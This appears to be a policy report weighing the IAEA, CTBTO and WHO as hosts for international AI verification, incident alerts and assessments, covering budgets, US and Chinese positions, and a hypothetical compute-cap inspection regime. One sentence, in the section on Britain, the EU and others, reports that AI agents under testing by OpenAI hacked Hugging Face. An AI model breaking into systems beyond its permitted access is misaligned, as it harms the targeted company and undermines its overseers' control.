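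The IAEA's regular budget is €442.1 million in 2026, the same as in 2025. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* follows "zero nominal growth", which means the same number of euros each year, regardless of prices. In the Korea Times article, two Australian specialists, one a former chief of staff to two IAEA directors general, trace this policy to the Geneva Group. This alliance of large Western contributors has worked since the 1960s to hold down the cost of international organizations. An AI program would therefore need an exception to the policy or money from the agency's other work.

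The size of the CTBTO's shortfall in 2026 is less clear. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that in August the EU called on members to settle their arrears "without further delay" and said it was concerned about a zero-growth budget there too. A lack of money would weaken the monitoring network gradually, because stations on remote islands and in the Arctic need technicians and spare parts, and a broken station sends no data until someone repairs it. The remaining stations would still detect large explosions but might miss small ones like the test alleged at Lop Nur.

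### The WHO's cuts

The WHO depends much less on dues, which by its account have made up less than 20% of its financing in recent years. The rest is voluntary, so when the United States left, the WHO lost far more than the American dues. Other donors also gave less.

The WHO cut its budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It merged 76 headquarters departments into 34 and lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026). Director-General Tedros called 2025 the hardest year in the organization's history. The $1.1 billion cut is smaller than the roughly $1.4 billion the United States had been giving every two years, according to the US health department.

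WHO members have agreed to raise their dues by 20% for 2026–27 so that the organization relies less on donations. China will in practice pay the largest share of the increase. It opposed the increase almost alone in the debate described in Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*, while many African and European governments spoke in favor. In October, 林 reported that the WHO still listed China's $500 million pledge as "to be confirmed". China's mission in Geneva has said that the sum includes its ordinary dues.

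The WHO could probably still afford a small panel of scientists to assess AI risks. An alert center staffed around the clock would be harder to justify to members when the WHO has just lost a quarter of its employees.

### What the United States has chosen to leave, and what it pays late

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of American membership in all international organizations. On 7 January 2026 he told his government to stop participating in or funding 66 of them, including 31 UN bodies, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). The IAEA and the CTBTO were not on the list, nor was the WHO, which the United States was already leaving. The list included the IPCC, the climate panel that some proposals would copy for AI.

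Organizations that stayed off the list were not guaranteed payment. The UN ended 2025 with record arrears of $1.57 billion, according to the United Nations (2026). In September 2026, just before the General Assembly's annual meeting, the United States paid $725 million toward the UN's regular budget. The payment preserved its vote in the Assembly, Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN* (2026) reported, but the United States still owed the regular budget $1.312 billion, more than a year and a half of its dues. An American official had said payments would depend on further UN reforms, and Washington could still use the remaining debt to bargain.

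Congress can also cause arrears. Since 1994 it has capped the US share of UN peacekeeping costs at 25%, below the 26.15% the UN now charges, so the debt grows each year even if the president pays everything Congress allows.

Weapons inspectorates have more support in Washington than most UN agencies do. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, writes that the State Department credited two leading nonproliferation agencies with directly advancing "U.S. national security, economic interests, and global stability". Stricker works at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank that is rarely sympathetic to international organizations, but complains that these agencies are still short of American money.

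The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a useful comparison because its inspectors, unlike the IAEA's, work under the same rules in the United States and China as everywhere else. By October 2026 the United States had paid about 20% of its dues for the year, according to *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a report by the Russian agency Prime citing the Washington Post. In November the OPCW was about €20 million short, a quarter of its €83 million budget. If the American share of that budget is close to its 22% share at the UN, the United States accounted for roughly €15 million of the shortfall.

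OPCW head Sabrina Dallafior told members on 23 November that she had ordered every part of the secretariat to pause operations from 1 December, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026). *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the work at risk includes destroying banned munitions in Syria, which the United States has said for years it wants gone. An AI inspectorate could not count on better treatment from the United States, particularly if it inspected American data centers.

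### A six-month delay in an AI inspection budget

If the IAEA's members added an AI inspection program costing €100 million a year, somewhat more than the OPCW's entire annual budget, and divided the cost as they do now, the United States and China would together owe €45 million and the other members €55 million. This example assumes that dues fall due on 1 January, the program starts with no reserve, and it spends about €8.3 million a month.

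| Paid on 1 January | United States and China pay | Money runs out | Gap by the time they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| €55 million (everyone else) | 1 July | Not before they pay | None; €5 million left |
| €40 million (some others also late) | 1 July | Late May | €10 million |
| €55 million | 1 October | Mid-July | €20 million |
| €55 million | Not that year | Mid-July | €45 million by the end of December |

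If all other members paid on time, the program could barely survive a six-month delay by the two largest payers, the United States and China. The second row is more realistic because other members also pay late, as the IAEA found in June 2026. A six-month delay is a reasonable assumption. At the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), neither country had paid any of its 2026 dues by the end of May, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). By the end of August, China had paid most of its dues, but the FAO had still received nothing from the United States.

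Even in the first row, managers would not know in May that the money was coming in July, so they would delay hiring and avoid signing contracts. The IAEA says the 2023 crisis disrupted its planning in a similar way. Salaries are a legal obligation, so managers would probably cut travel and equipment first, which would leave inspectors employed in Vienna but unable to visit the data centers.

For most of the IAEA's present work, the countries that pay late are different from the countries it inspects. Japan cannot stop inspections of its reactors by withholding dues, because it pays only a small part of the cost. In an AI agreement, the United States or China could interrupt inspections of its own data centers by withholding dues and claim that the payment was merely late. The other country would have to guess whether the cause was a budget dispute or an attempt to hide a forbidden training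 run.

### Other ways to pay

A larger reserve is the simplest remedy. The IAEA has a Working Capital Fund to cover late payments, and in its *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025), the European Union said it looked forward to a proposal from Grossi on the fund. The fund long stood at about €15 million, less than two weeks of regular spending. A €50 million reserve for the AI program would cover half a year even if nobody paid. If only the United States stopped paying its share of about €25 million a year, the reserve would last two years. A reserve gives no payer extra influence, but members would have to put in the money before inspections began, and a government that wanted weak inspections could oppose refilling it.

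Earmarked gifts are quicker to arrange, and the IAEA already depends on them. About €185 million of the work it planned for 2025 could go ahead only if donors paid for it. The United States has long been a large donor, and China has become a significant one. The Korea Times article warns that such money can give donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. In 2001 the Bush administration said it would keep supporting the CTBTO's monitoring network but not preparations for on-site inspections. An AI donor could be just as selective, for example by paying inspectors to count chips but not to examine what the chips were running. If American gifts paid for inspections in China, the Chinese government would have reason to doubt the inspectors' independence.

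Levies on companies would raise money without a parliament having to approve dues each year. The WHO already has a similar scheme, in which companies that make flu vaccines, drugs and tests and use its global flu network together contribute $28 million a year. That was half the network's running cost when members agreed the scheme. A closer model is the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which bill companies directly according to how much oil they receive by sea. Member states report the quantities. However, the United States is not a member of the Funds, and China takes part only for Hong Kong.

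For AI, the charge could depend on how much compute a company owns. The five American companies that own most of the world's compute would then pay most of the charge, and €100 million a year would be a small expense for them. They would want a say in return, probably over how often inspectors came and what inspectors could see. Fixing the rate by treaty and sending the money to a common fund would limit that influence. Governments would still have to make the companies pay, and the US government could tell American companies to stop paying.

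The best protection would be for the United States and China each to deposit at least a year's dues before the first inspection, which neither could reclaim by leaving. Equal deposits would be fairer than the present scale of dues, since each country would be paying mainly to have the other inspected. If either failed to top up its deposit, the other would find out while the inspectors still had a year's money.

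## What the AI powers say about international control of AI

No AI power has agreed to let an international body inspect its AI laboratories. The United States rejects international governance of AI altogether. China supports it through the UN but has not said whether foreign inspectors could enter a Chinese company. By early December 2026, none of the governments in the table had publicly proposed the IAEA, the CTBTO or the WHO as a host for any of the four AI tasks.

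| | Any international oversight? | International inspection of its own laboratories? | Host named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Refuses, but talks directly to China | Refuses, by implication | None |
| China | Yes, through the UN | Silent | A UN panel for assessments; none for inspection |
| United Kingdom | Yes, if nonbinding or light | Silent | None |
| EU | Yes | Silent, though its own regulator can demand access to models | None for inspection |
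| France | Yes, and wants stronger controls | Silent | None |
| India | Yes, in principle | Silent | None |
| Russia | Has signed up to China's new AI organization | Silent | That organization, for cooperation |

"Silent" means the government has taken no clear public position, so it could still agree to inspections without reversing itself. The United States would have to change its policy to agree to them.

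### The American refusal

President Trump made his most recent statements on the subject on 19 November 2026, when he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence but "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control or suppress the technology. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI.

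In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. Days later the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, quickly wrote on X that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control" and that the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

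The United States has opposed international control of AI since 2025. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn, the United States called efforts to control AI "through the UN or other global bodies" counterproductive. That wording could cover the IAEA and the CTBTO, although the statement names neither.

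In February 2026, Kratsios repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" and arguing that AI governance "must be local" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The White House offered other countries "real AI sovereignty" instead (*U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The offer also has a commercial side. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* explains that the administration wants partners to build national AI systems on American infrastructure and to adopt American standards and governance models.

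The most telling evidence is the General Assembly's vote in February 2026 to appoint the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to summarize research on the technology's risks and benefits once a year, and the panel cannot make rules or demand information. The appointments won the votes of 117 countries, including China, Russia and most American allies. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach by the UN, although two of its members are American scientists. Scientific assessment is the least intrusive of the four AI tasks, so a government that votes against it is unlikely to welcome inspectors.

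American policy was different under President Biden. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed by consensus, and that September it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The convention is binding, but it has no inspectors and lets governments exempt national security. The Stimson Center noted the change in American tone at the Security Council in 2025. Later presidents could change the policy back and forth.

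### Whether the American position has moved since September 2026

The administration has not changed its position on international bodies, but it now talks to China about the dangers of AI and has persuaded American companies to accept outside auditors.

The administration used to give doubts about the dangers of AI as one reason for opposing international governance, but it now seems to take those dangers more seriously. CSIS notes that in 2025 Kratsios dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation". A year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Yet the administration opposes international governance as firmly as before. Its opposition therefore probably has more to do with sovereignty and commercial advantage than with doubts about the risk, and further warnings from scientists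 may not change it.

### Trump's plan for verifying the bioweapons ban

Trump is open to some forms of international verification. On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios spoke to the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role, but he did not explain how the system would work.

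Under this plan, AI would help inspectors look for biological weapons, but nobody would gain a right to examine AI companies. The offer is still unusual for the United States, which is a large part of the reason the convention has had no inspectors since it took effect in 1975. In 2001, after more than six years of negotiations on an inspection system, the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats but would expose American biodefense work and drug companies' secrets.

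An American negotiator could make almost the same argument about AI, with model weights in place of drug formulas. The Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty in 1997 on the condition that no sample collected in the United States go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. A similar condition in an AI treaty would stop inspectors from taking training records out of the country.

### Oversight inside the United States

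The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and domestic. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

The federal government also reviews advanced models under an executive order of 2 June. That review is voluntary too, and its rules were still secret in September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish them.

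An auditor could eventually produce the kind of evidence another government would want, such as evidence that a company's records of its training runs are accurate. But China would have little reason to trust a review whose rules it could not read, or an auditor whom an American company had chosen and paid.

Some members of Congress want the government to have compulsory powers:

- In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers of the most advanced models submit them to the Department of Energy for testing and hand over code and model weights on request. The department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it knows how to handle secrets.
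- Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, from May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a means of confirming their location. It would help the United States track chips abroad but give other countries no right to check chips in America.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes it, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

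The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers only American companies, but it would do the most for a future agreement with China, because a government can't promise foreign inspectors access to records it has no legal power to obtain itself.

### What China supports

China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention limits on AI development or any way to verify them.

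China usually says that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI, but it evidently wants bilateral talks with the United States as well. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) records a September 2026 exchange in which a reporter asked whether the new dialogue with Washington meant that China was moving toward the American preference for bilateral talks, and whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered neither question directly. He repeated the line about the UN and said that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) also reports that willingness.

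China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is its fullest statement of what it wants from the UN. The plan backs the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of UN meetings where governments exchange views. It calls for established bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union, to write technical standards. On safety, it calls for risk assessments, testing and sharing information about threats. These proposals cover three of the four AI tasks, at least loosely, but the plan does not propose inspectors or limits on training.

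China has good reason to be wary of limits, because it has far less compute than the United States and an agreement that froze the present distribution would keep it behind. A cap on the size of any single training run would suit China better, because it would restrain the United States first.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang presented the action plan at a conference in Shanghai, where he also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, but not the United States. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

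Xinhua calls the signatories "founding members" but does not say when the agreement will enter into force or how many ratifications that requires. The organization will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and Xinhua mentions no inspection powers.

The new Chinese-led body could complicate the search for a host. If China wants an international organization to issue AI standards or train officials from poorer countries, it now has one at home, with members it recruited. The United States would not accept that organization as a neutral inspector, just as China would not accept one founded by the United States. An older, less partisan organization is therefore slightly more attractive for inspections.

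### China's record on admitting inspectors

Chinese companies are used to inspections by their own government. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI services to the public to cooperate with official inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. But China's record with foreign inspectors is mixed.

China has accepted routine inspections under fixed rules. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when the treaty took effect in 1997, and it admits the treaty's inspectors to its chemical plants. In 2002 it became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force, although its protocol is narrow.

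China has been much less willing to accept inspections that follow an accusation. In the test ban negotiations, it wanted on-site inspections to require approval by two thirds of the Executive Council, while Western governments wanted them to go ahead more easily. The requirement of 30 votes out of 51 was a late compromise to satisfy China. In July 2021, the WHO proposed a second study of the origins of COVID-19 that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, said China could not accept the plan, which he said showed "arrogance toward science".

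In 2024 China also suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Disputes over other issues could disrupt any AI inspection agreement in the same way.

The pattern favors an agreement with regularly scheduled visits, which neither country could portray as an accusation. But the pattern is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because a fertilizer plant has few secrets that matter to the Chinese state, whereas a leading AI laboratory might have many.

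### What the US–China talks of 2026 produced

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but announced no result. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration took up AI again as part of its trade negotiations with China, and the talks moved quickly in the autumn of 2026.

| 2026 | What happened |
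|---|---|
| 20 September | Bessent proposes an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan |
| 23–25 September | Xi visits Washington; the two sides agree on an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| 16 November | The United States further restricts China's access to advanced AI chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Trump says they want "minimum guardrails" |
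| 20 November | Bessent says the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI |

China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue within US-China trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side left chip export controls out of the proposal. Leaving them out made agreement easier but postponed the subject that China probably cares about most.

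The two governments published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The American version calls the technology "super intelligence" throughout, while the Chinese version says "AI", although Stan reports that both leaders agreed to use the new name. The difference in wording is harmless in these texts, but in a treaty that capped "superintelligence" it would matter a great deal whether the word meant all AI or only systems far beyond human ability.

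Neither text defines an incident. In a speech in New York in November, Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the two countries would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, without committing to slow development. Bessent warned that Americans should "harbour no illusions" about their differences with China, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026).

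By 17 November the next round of the dialogue had not taken place, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit two days later does not mention the dialogue or the channel.

The agreement on military decisions is also uncertain. Bessent described it to CNBC after the summit, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but Xinhua's account includes only Xi's general remark about human control. An agreement as broad as Bessent suggests would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear promise, but it would be very hard to verify because nobody outside a military can see who approved a strike.

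These results are small, and Wu (2026) wrote in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the September summit produced "no major breakthroughs". An alert channel is still worth having if someone answers. Both countries seem to know that a call may go unanswered, since in September they also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense chiefs and China declined.

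Relations could worsen again quickly. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal among the strains. The AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs or rare earths might interrupt it.

No third party takes part in these talks, which is their most important feature for the question of a host. The United States and China have agreed to do one of the four AI tasks, incident alerts, in a very basic form and on their own. Neither has suggested that an international organization should run the channel or keep a record of the alerts.

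### Britain, the EU, France, India and Russia

The General Assembly of September 2026 showed how isolated the United States is on international control of AI, at least in public. Aguirre, a campaigner, stresses whatever favors control in describing the week, but lists specific events. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the UN's scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland, Norway and 20 other countries declared that humans must keep control of AI. On 22 September Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and French President Emmanuel Macron and Finnish President Alexander Stubb pressed for stronger controls. Macron's call commits France to very little until France says who would enforce those controls.

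The **United Kingdom** has done more to test AI models than to negotiate treaties about them. Its AI Security Institute examines advanced models under voluntary agreements with companies, including American ones. In 2023 the British press reported that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted London to host a new regulator modeled on the IAEA, but his government settled for a summit and the institute. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit, though for nearly the opposite reason. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security.

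The **EU** has the strongest powers over foreign companies. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model sold in Europe, including its source code, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. This is the closest thing in current law to foreign inspection of American AI. But the Commission regulates only its own market, so a company can avoid these powers by not selling there. The Trump administration has attacked European digital rules as discrimination against American firms and threatened tariffs in response, which suggests it would also oppose an international inspectorate.

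**India** has asked for global rules without saying who should apply them. In November 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed a "global compact" on AI, with human oversight and safety built into the design of systems. India has rejected the NPT for half a century because the treaty gives five countries special rights, so it would probably object to an AI agreement that the United States and China wrote for themselves and then opened to everyone else.

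**Russia** signed the agreement on China's new organization and voted for the UN panel, but has not said whether it would admit AI inspectors. Vadim Kozyulin, of the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban would be "practically impossible". He cited the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users, and the ease of building AI into other systems. This is a scholar's opinion, not government policy, and it is a stronger argument against controlling every use of AI than against counting the chips in a few hundred large data centers.

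### What the companies say they would accept

The companies sound more willing than their governments to accept international control, although their proposals have become more modest. In 2023, OpenAI's founders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" that could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict how companies deployed their models. In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue briefed the Security Council. By Aguirre's account, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Common standards would be useful, but companies can follow them without admitting inspectors.

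Altman has also been more cautious about binding rules at home. In May 2025 he told the Senate that it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models. The 2023 proposal applied only above a high threshold of capability, so the two positions do not strictly contradict each other. But his testimony suggests that OpenAI might support an inspectorate in general while contesting each of its powers.

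In January 2026, Amodei said it was very hard to make an enforceable agreement under which the US and China both slowed down. By September he was worried enough to propose a three-stage plan to restrain the industry's growth, Lenta.ru reports. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in 2025 that an international research center could work alongside a body like the IAEA, which would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere.

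The companies risk little by making such statements while Washington refuses. Their responses to existing rules are more informative. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes commitments to assess and report serious risks. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty. Some of the largest owners of compute would therefore probably cooperate with light oversight, and at least one would have to be forced.

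Nvidia's consent would matter as much as any AI laboratory's, because verification would be far cheaper if chips could transmit their location. In August 2025 the company said its chips had no "kill switches" or "backdoors" and should never have them. By December it had developed software that could confirm a chip's location, and customers could choose whether to install it.

China objected to the idea even before that software existed. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained a hidden way to track or disable it. Nvidia denied that it did. China sees a chip that sends data to Washington as a security risk, just as Americans would see a Huawei chip that sent data to Beijing. Both governments might be less hostile to a device that sent data only to an inspectorate in which they had equal say, but neither has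 said that it would allow one.

Chinese developers have said little about international control of AI. In 2024 one of them, Zhipu, joined OpenAI, Google and other companies in the safety commitments announced at a summit in Seoul, which include publishing how they will manage severe risks, but DeepSeek did not join. Chinese companies are unlikely to invite foreign inspectors before their government does, so their silence is weaker evidence of their views than an American company's would be.

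## Judging each body for each AI task

None of the three organizations could inspect American and Chinese data centers today, but each could do some lighter AI work without the support of both governments. The table lists the answers to the six questions for each organization and its ratings for the four AI tasks.

| | IAEA | CTBTO | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the needed states members? | Mostly: the United States and China belong, but Taiwan does not | Mostly: both have signed, but Taiwan cannot | No: the United States has left, and Taiwan is outside |
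| Are they bound? | Barely: both choose which sites inspectors see | Barely: neither has ratified | China must report outbreaks; the United States says it need not |
| Can they leave? | Yes, by written notice | Yes: a letter can cancel a signature | In practice yes, as the United States showed |
| Does the governing organ decide on evidence? | Partly: alliances explain most great-power votes | It leaves judgments to governments, so this has hardly come up | Partly: Beijing keeps Taiwan out whatever the health case |
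| Do members pay? | Yes, but the largest payers are often late | Mostly, with some arrears | The United States does not |
| Have the AI powers consented? | No: neither has proposed it | No: neither has proposed it | No: the United States rejects the organization itself |
| **Verifying limits** | Poor: it has inspectors but no AI mandate or right of entry | Poor: it cannot yet inspect even a nuclear test site | Poor: it has no inspectors and no American member |
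| **Monitoring network** | Fair: it already analyzes public information, though only on nuclear matters | Fair: it runs a network on signatures alone, but AI sensors would have to be inside data centers | Poor: it relies heavily on what governments report |
| **Incident alerts** | Fair: it already relays warnings of nuclear accidents | Poor: it collects sensor data, not governments' reports of their own accidents | Fair for outbreaks involving AI, poor for anything else |
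| **Assessments and standards** | Good for AI in nuclear plants, poor beyond that | Poor: its field is the detection of explosions | Good for AI in medicine, poor beyond that |

### Which tasks can do without a great power

A scientific assessment can go ahead without one of the AI powers because it relies mostly on published research. The UN's AI panel has two American members even though the United States voted against its appointment. Such a panel misses whatever companies keep private. Other governments can still use its reports even if the US government ignores them.

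The absence of the United States would do more harm to an incident alert system, which would miss incidents at the companies that own most of the world's compute. The United States and China plan to warn each other directly, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. But neither government has promised to warn anyone else. An AI agent that broke into computer networks could easily reach a third country, so a host could usefully pass on the two countries' warnings. The IAEA is the most practical candidate because it already runs a round-the-clock emergency center for nuclear accidents, though its members would have to agree to the wider job.

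Inspection cannot work without both the United States and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, points out that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

### A US–China cap with the IAEA as inspector

Suppose the United States and China agree that no developer may use more than, say, 10²⁷ operations on a single training run, and they ask the IAEA to check that developers comply.

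The agency would first have to decide whether it could accept. Article III.A.5 of the IAEA Statute lets it apply safeguards "to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" at the parties' request. The phrase "in the field of atomic energy" appears only later in the sentence, in the part about requests from a single state. The two governments could argue that "any" arrangement includes an AI treaty, but that is a strained reading of a statute about atomic energy. A former IAEA lawyer says in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) that the same article covered the Trilateral Initiative, but that plan was for plutonium and uranium.

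Any member could dispute the decision and try to take it to the International Court of Justice. Iran would have a motive, because it could offer to drop its objection in return for something else. An amendment would settle the matter but would probably take many years.

A separate treaty would avoid most of this trouble. It would set the cap and create its own small secretariat, which could hire the IAEA to train inspectors and supply seals and cameras. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, notes in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that governments likewise set up the IAEA under one treaty and limited nuclear weapons under another.

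The treaty on the ITER fusion reactor is an encouraging example. According to the IAEA, it needed approval from all seven parties, including the United States, China and Russia, and the agency's director general is its depositary, the official who receives the ratifications. The treaty took effect eleven months after signature. But its parties were sharing the results of an experiment and did not have to let in inspectors.

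### Getting the inspectors in

Next, each country would need an inspection agreement, which would be useless for AI if it took thirteen years, as the American nuclear agreement did. President Johnson made the American offer in December 1967, but according to the U.S. State Department, the agreement was signed only in November 1977 and took effect in December 1980.

The content of an AI agreement would matter as much as the speed. In 1993 the United States put ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under voluntary safeguards, but it could have withdrawn them at any time, according to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*. Shea ran the IAEA's office for the initiative. Its negotiators chose new agreements that would keep material under inspection permanently. An AI agreement would need the same rule for every data center above a certain size.

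The initiative also offers a way to protect secrets. Its equipment would have measured a sealed container and shown inspectors only "pass" or "fail". Similar equipment for AI oversight could read a data center's records and show only whether any run had exceeded the cap. The negotiators never settled how each side could trust equipment that the other side's experts had handled, and negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same problem.

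They would also have to decide how much undetected cheating to tolerate. The Trilateral negotiators assumed that diverting about 1% of the monitored stock could matter strategically. If a country had the equivalent of five million Nvidia H100 chips, 1% would be 50,000. An H100 manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 50,000 of them would take about 19 months to reach the cap. Inspectors would have time to find them, although better algorithms would let a cheater achieve more with the same chips.

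Politics could end the effort before any inspection takes place. By November 2001 the United States and Russia had almost agreed on a model text, but the new Bush and Putin administrations lost interest. A sensible start would therefore be simple visits while the governments that signed are still in office. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspection can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready.

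### Six missing weeks in Texas

Suppose the inspectors do get in and find six weeks of records missing at a Texas data center with the equivalent of a million H100s. The operator blames a storage failure and says the chips were serving customers. At full capacity, the site could have reached the agreement's cap in 29 days, so six weeks would have been enough for a run about 45% over the cap.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, so that inspectors could still have other evidence if one layer fails. They could compare the operator's account with network traffic, data from devices attached to the chips, and interviews with staff. But they might only be able to report an unexplained gap, which is weaker than proof of a violation.

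The IAEA's Board would be too slow, because it usually meets five times a year and a developer could start and finish a forbidden run between two meetings. The agency has traditionally scheduled inspections of nuclear material by how quickly a state could make a bomb from it, which means about once a month for separated plutonium. Inspectors would need to check a data center of this size at least as often, and a committee would need to be able to meet within days.

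The Board's answer might also depend on whose data center it was. On the 2025–26 Board, the United States and its allies held 14 of the 35 seats. If they all voted together, ten of the other 21 members abstained and the remaining 11 opposed them, a finding against the United States would fail by 14 votes to 11. With the same split, a finding over the same gap at a Chinese site would pass by 14 to 11.

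Even if the Board reported the United States to the Security Council, the United States could veto any sanctions. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some decisions about settling it peacefully, but this rule does not apply to sanctions, and the Council has rarely enforced it.

China would then have to choose its own response, and it might abandon the whole agreement over what could have been a storage failure. The agreement could reduce that risk by treating an unexplained gap as the largest run the site could have completed, and letting the other country carry out one run of the same size. Operators would then have a good reason to keep backups. But every gap would weaken the cap, so this would work only if gaps were rare.

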